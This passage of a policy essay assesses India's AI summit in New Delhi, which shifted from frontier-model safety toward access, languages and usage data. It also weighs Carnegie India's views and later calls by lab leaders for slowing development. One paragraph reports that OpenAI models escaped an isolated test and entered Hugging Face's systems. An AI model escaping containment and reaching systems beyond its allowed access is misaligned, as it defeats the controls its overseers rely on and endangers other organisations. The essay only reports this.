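It is less clear that the companies caused this change. Sixteen of them signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, so a host can invite companies and still ask them about safety. The shift was already under way in Paris, and in New Delhi the American government rejected global rules most firmly, while Hassabis called for minimum standards. India itself chose to ask its guests about usage and languages.

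Indian officials saw the change as an improvement because, as S. Krishnan had argued in December, it turned attention to the benefits AI could bring. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that a summit can legitimately aim to get AI to the people who could use it, even before governments settle safety questions.

Carnegie India's researchers point to the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects that other countries can copy. One entry describes Adalat AI's work in Indian courts. The company is now testing its system in African countries, where similar legal traditions make it easier to adapt. The researchers aren't neutral, since Carnegie India contributed to the Commons, but they sensibly suggest including projects that failed.

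Amlan Mohanty, a Carnegie India fellow who advises the government on AI policy, denied that the summit had abandoned safety. He told Jett and Perlo that it took "a very expansive view of what safety means", including AI's effects on jobs as well as malicious use and threats to national security. He thought the two company commitments reflected this broader view.

The case for wider access is strong. A health worker who cannot use AI in her own language gets little from a summit about the most advanced models, and a bad medical answer in Hindi is a safety problem too. But Mohanty's broader definition would be more convincing if the summit's main agreements had continued to address the older risks while adding new ones. Data on jobs cannot show whether a model would help someone attack a power grid, and neither company commitment addresses that risk.

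Events later in the year made this omission look more serious. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In October, CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reported analysts' view that India was not yet building the most advanced AI, so wider adoption and its consequences were more immediate concerns. That is a reasonable order of priorities for India's own companies, but a dangerous model can harm India even if it was built elsewhere.

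By September, Amodei was calling for companies to slow the development of more capable AI so that safety work could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him, according to MK's *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026). The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes India and China, met in New Delhi that month and called for accessible and safe AI, but proposed no limits on developing it. MK thought India had missed a chance to demand a temporary pause with independent inspectors inside the companies. India had brought three of the four men who backed a slowdown to New Delhi in February, and had asked their companies for usage data and better language tests.
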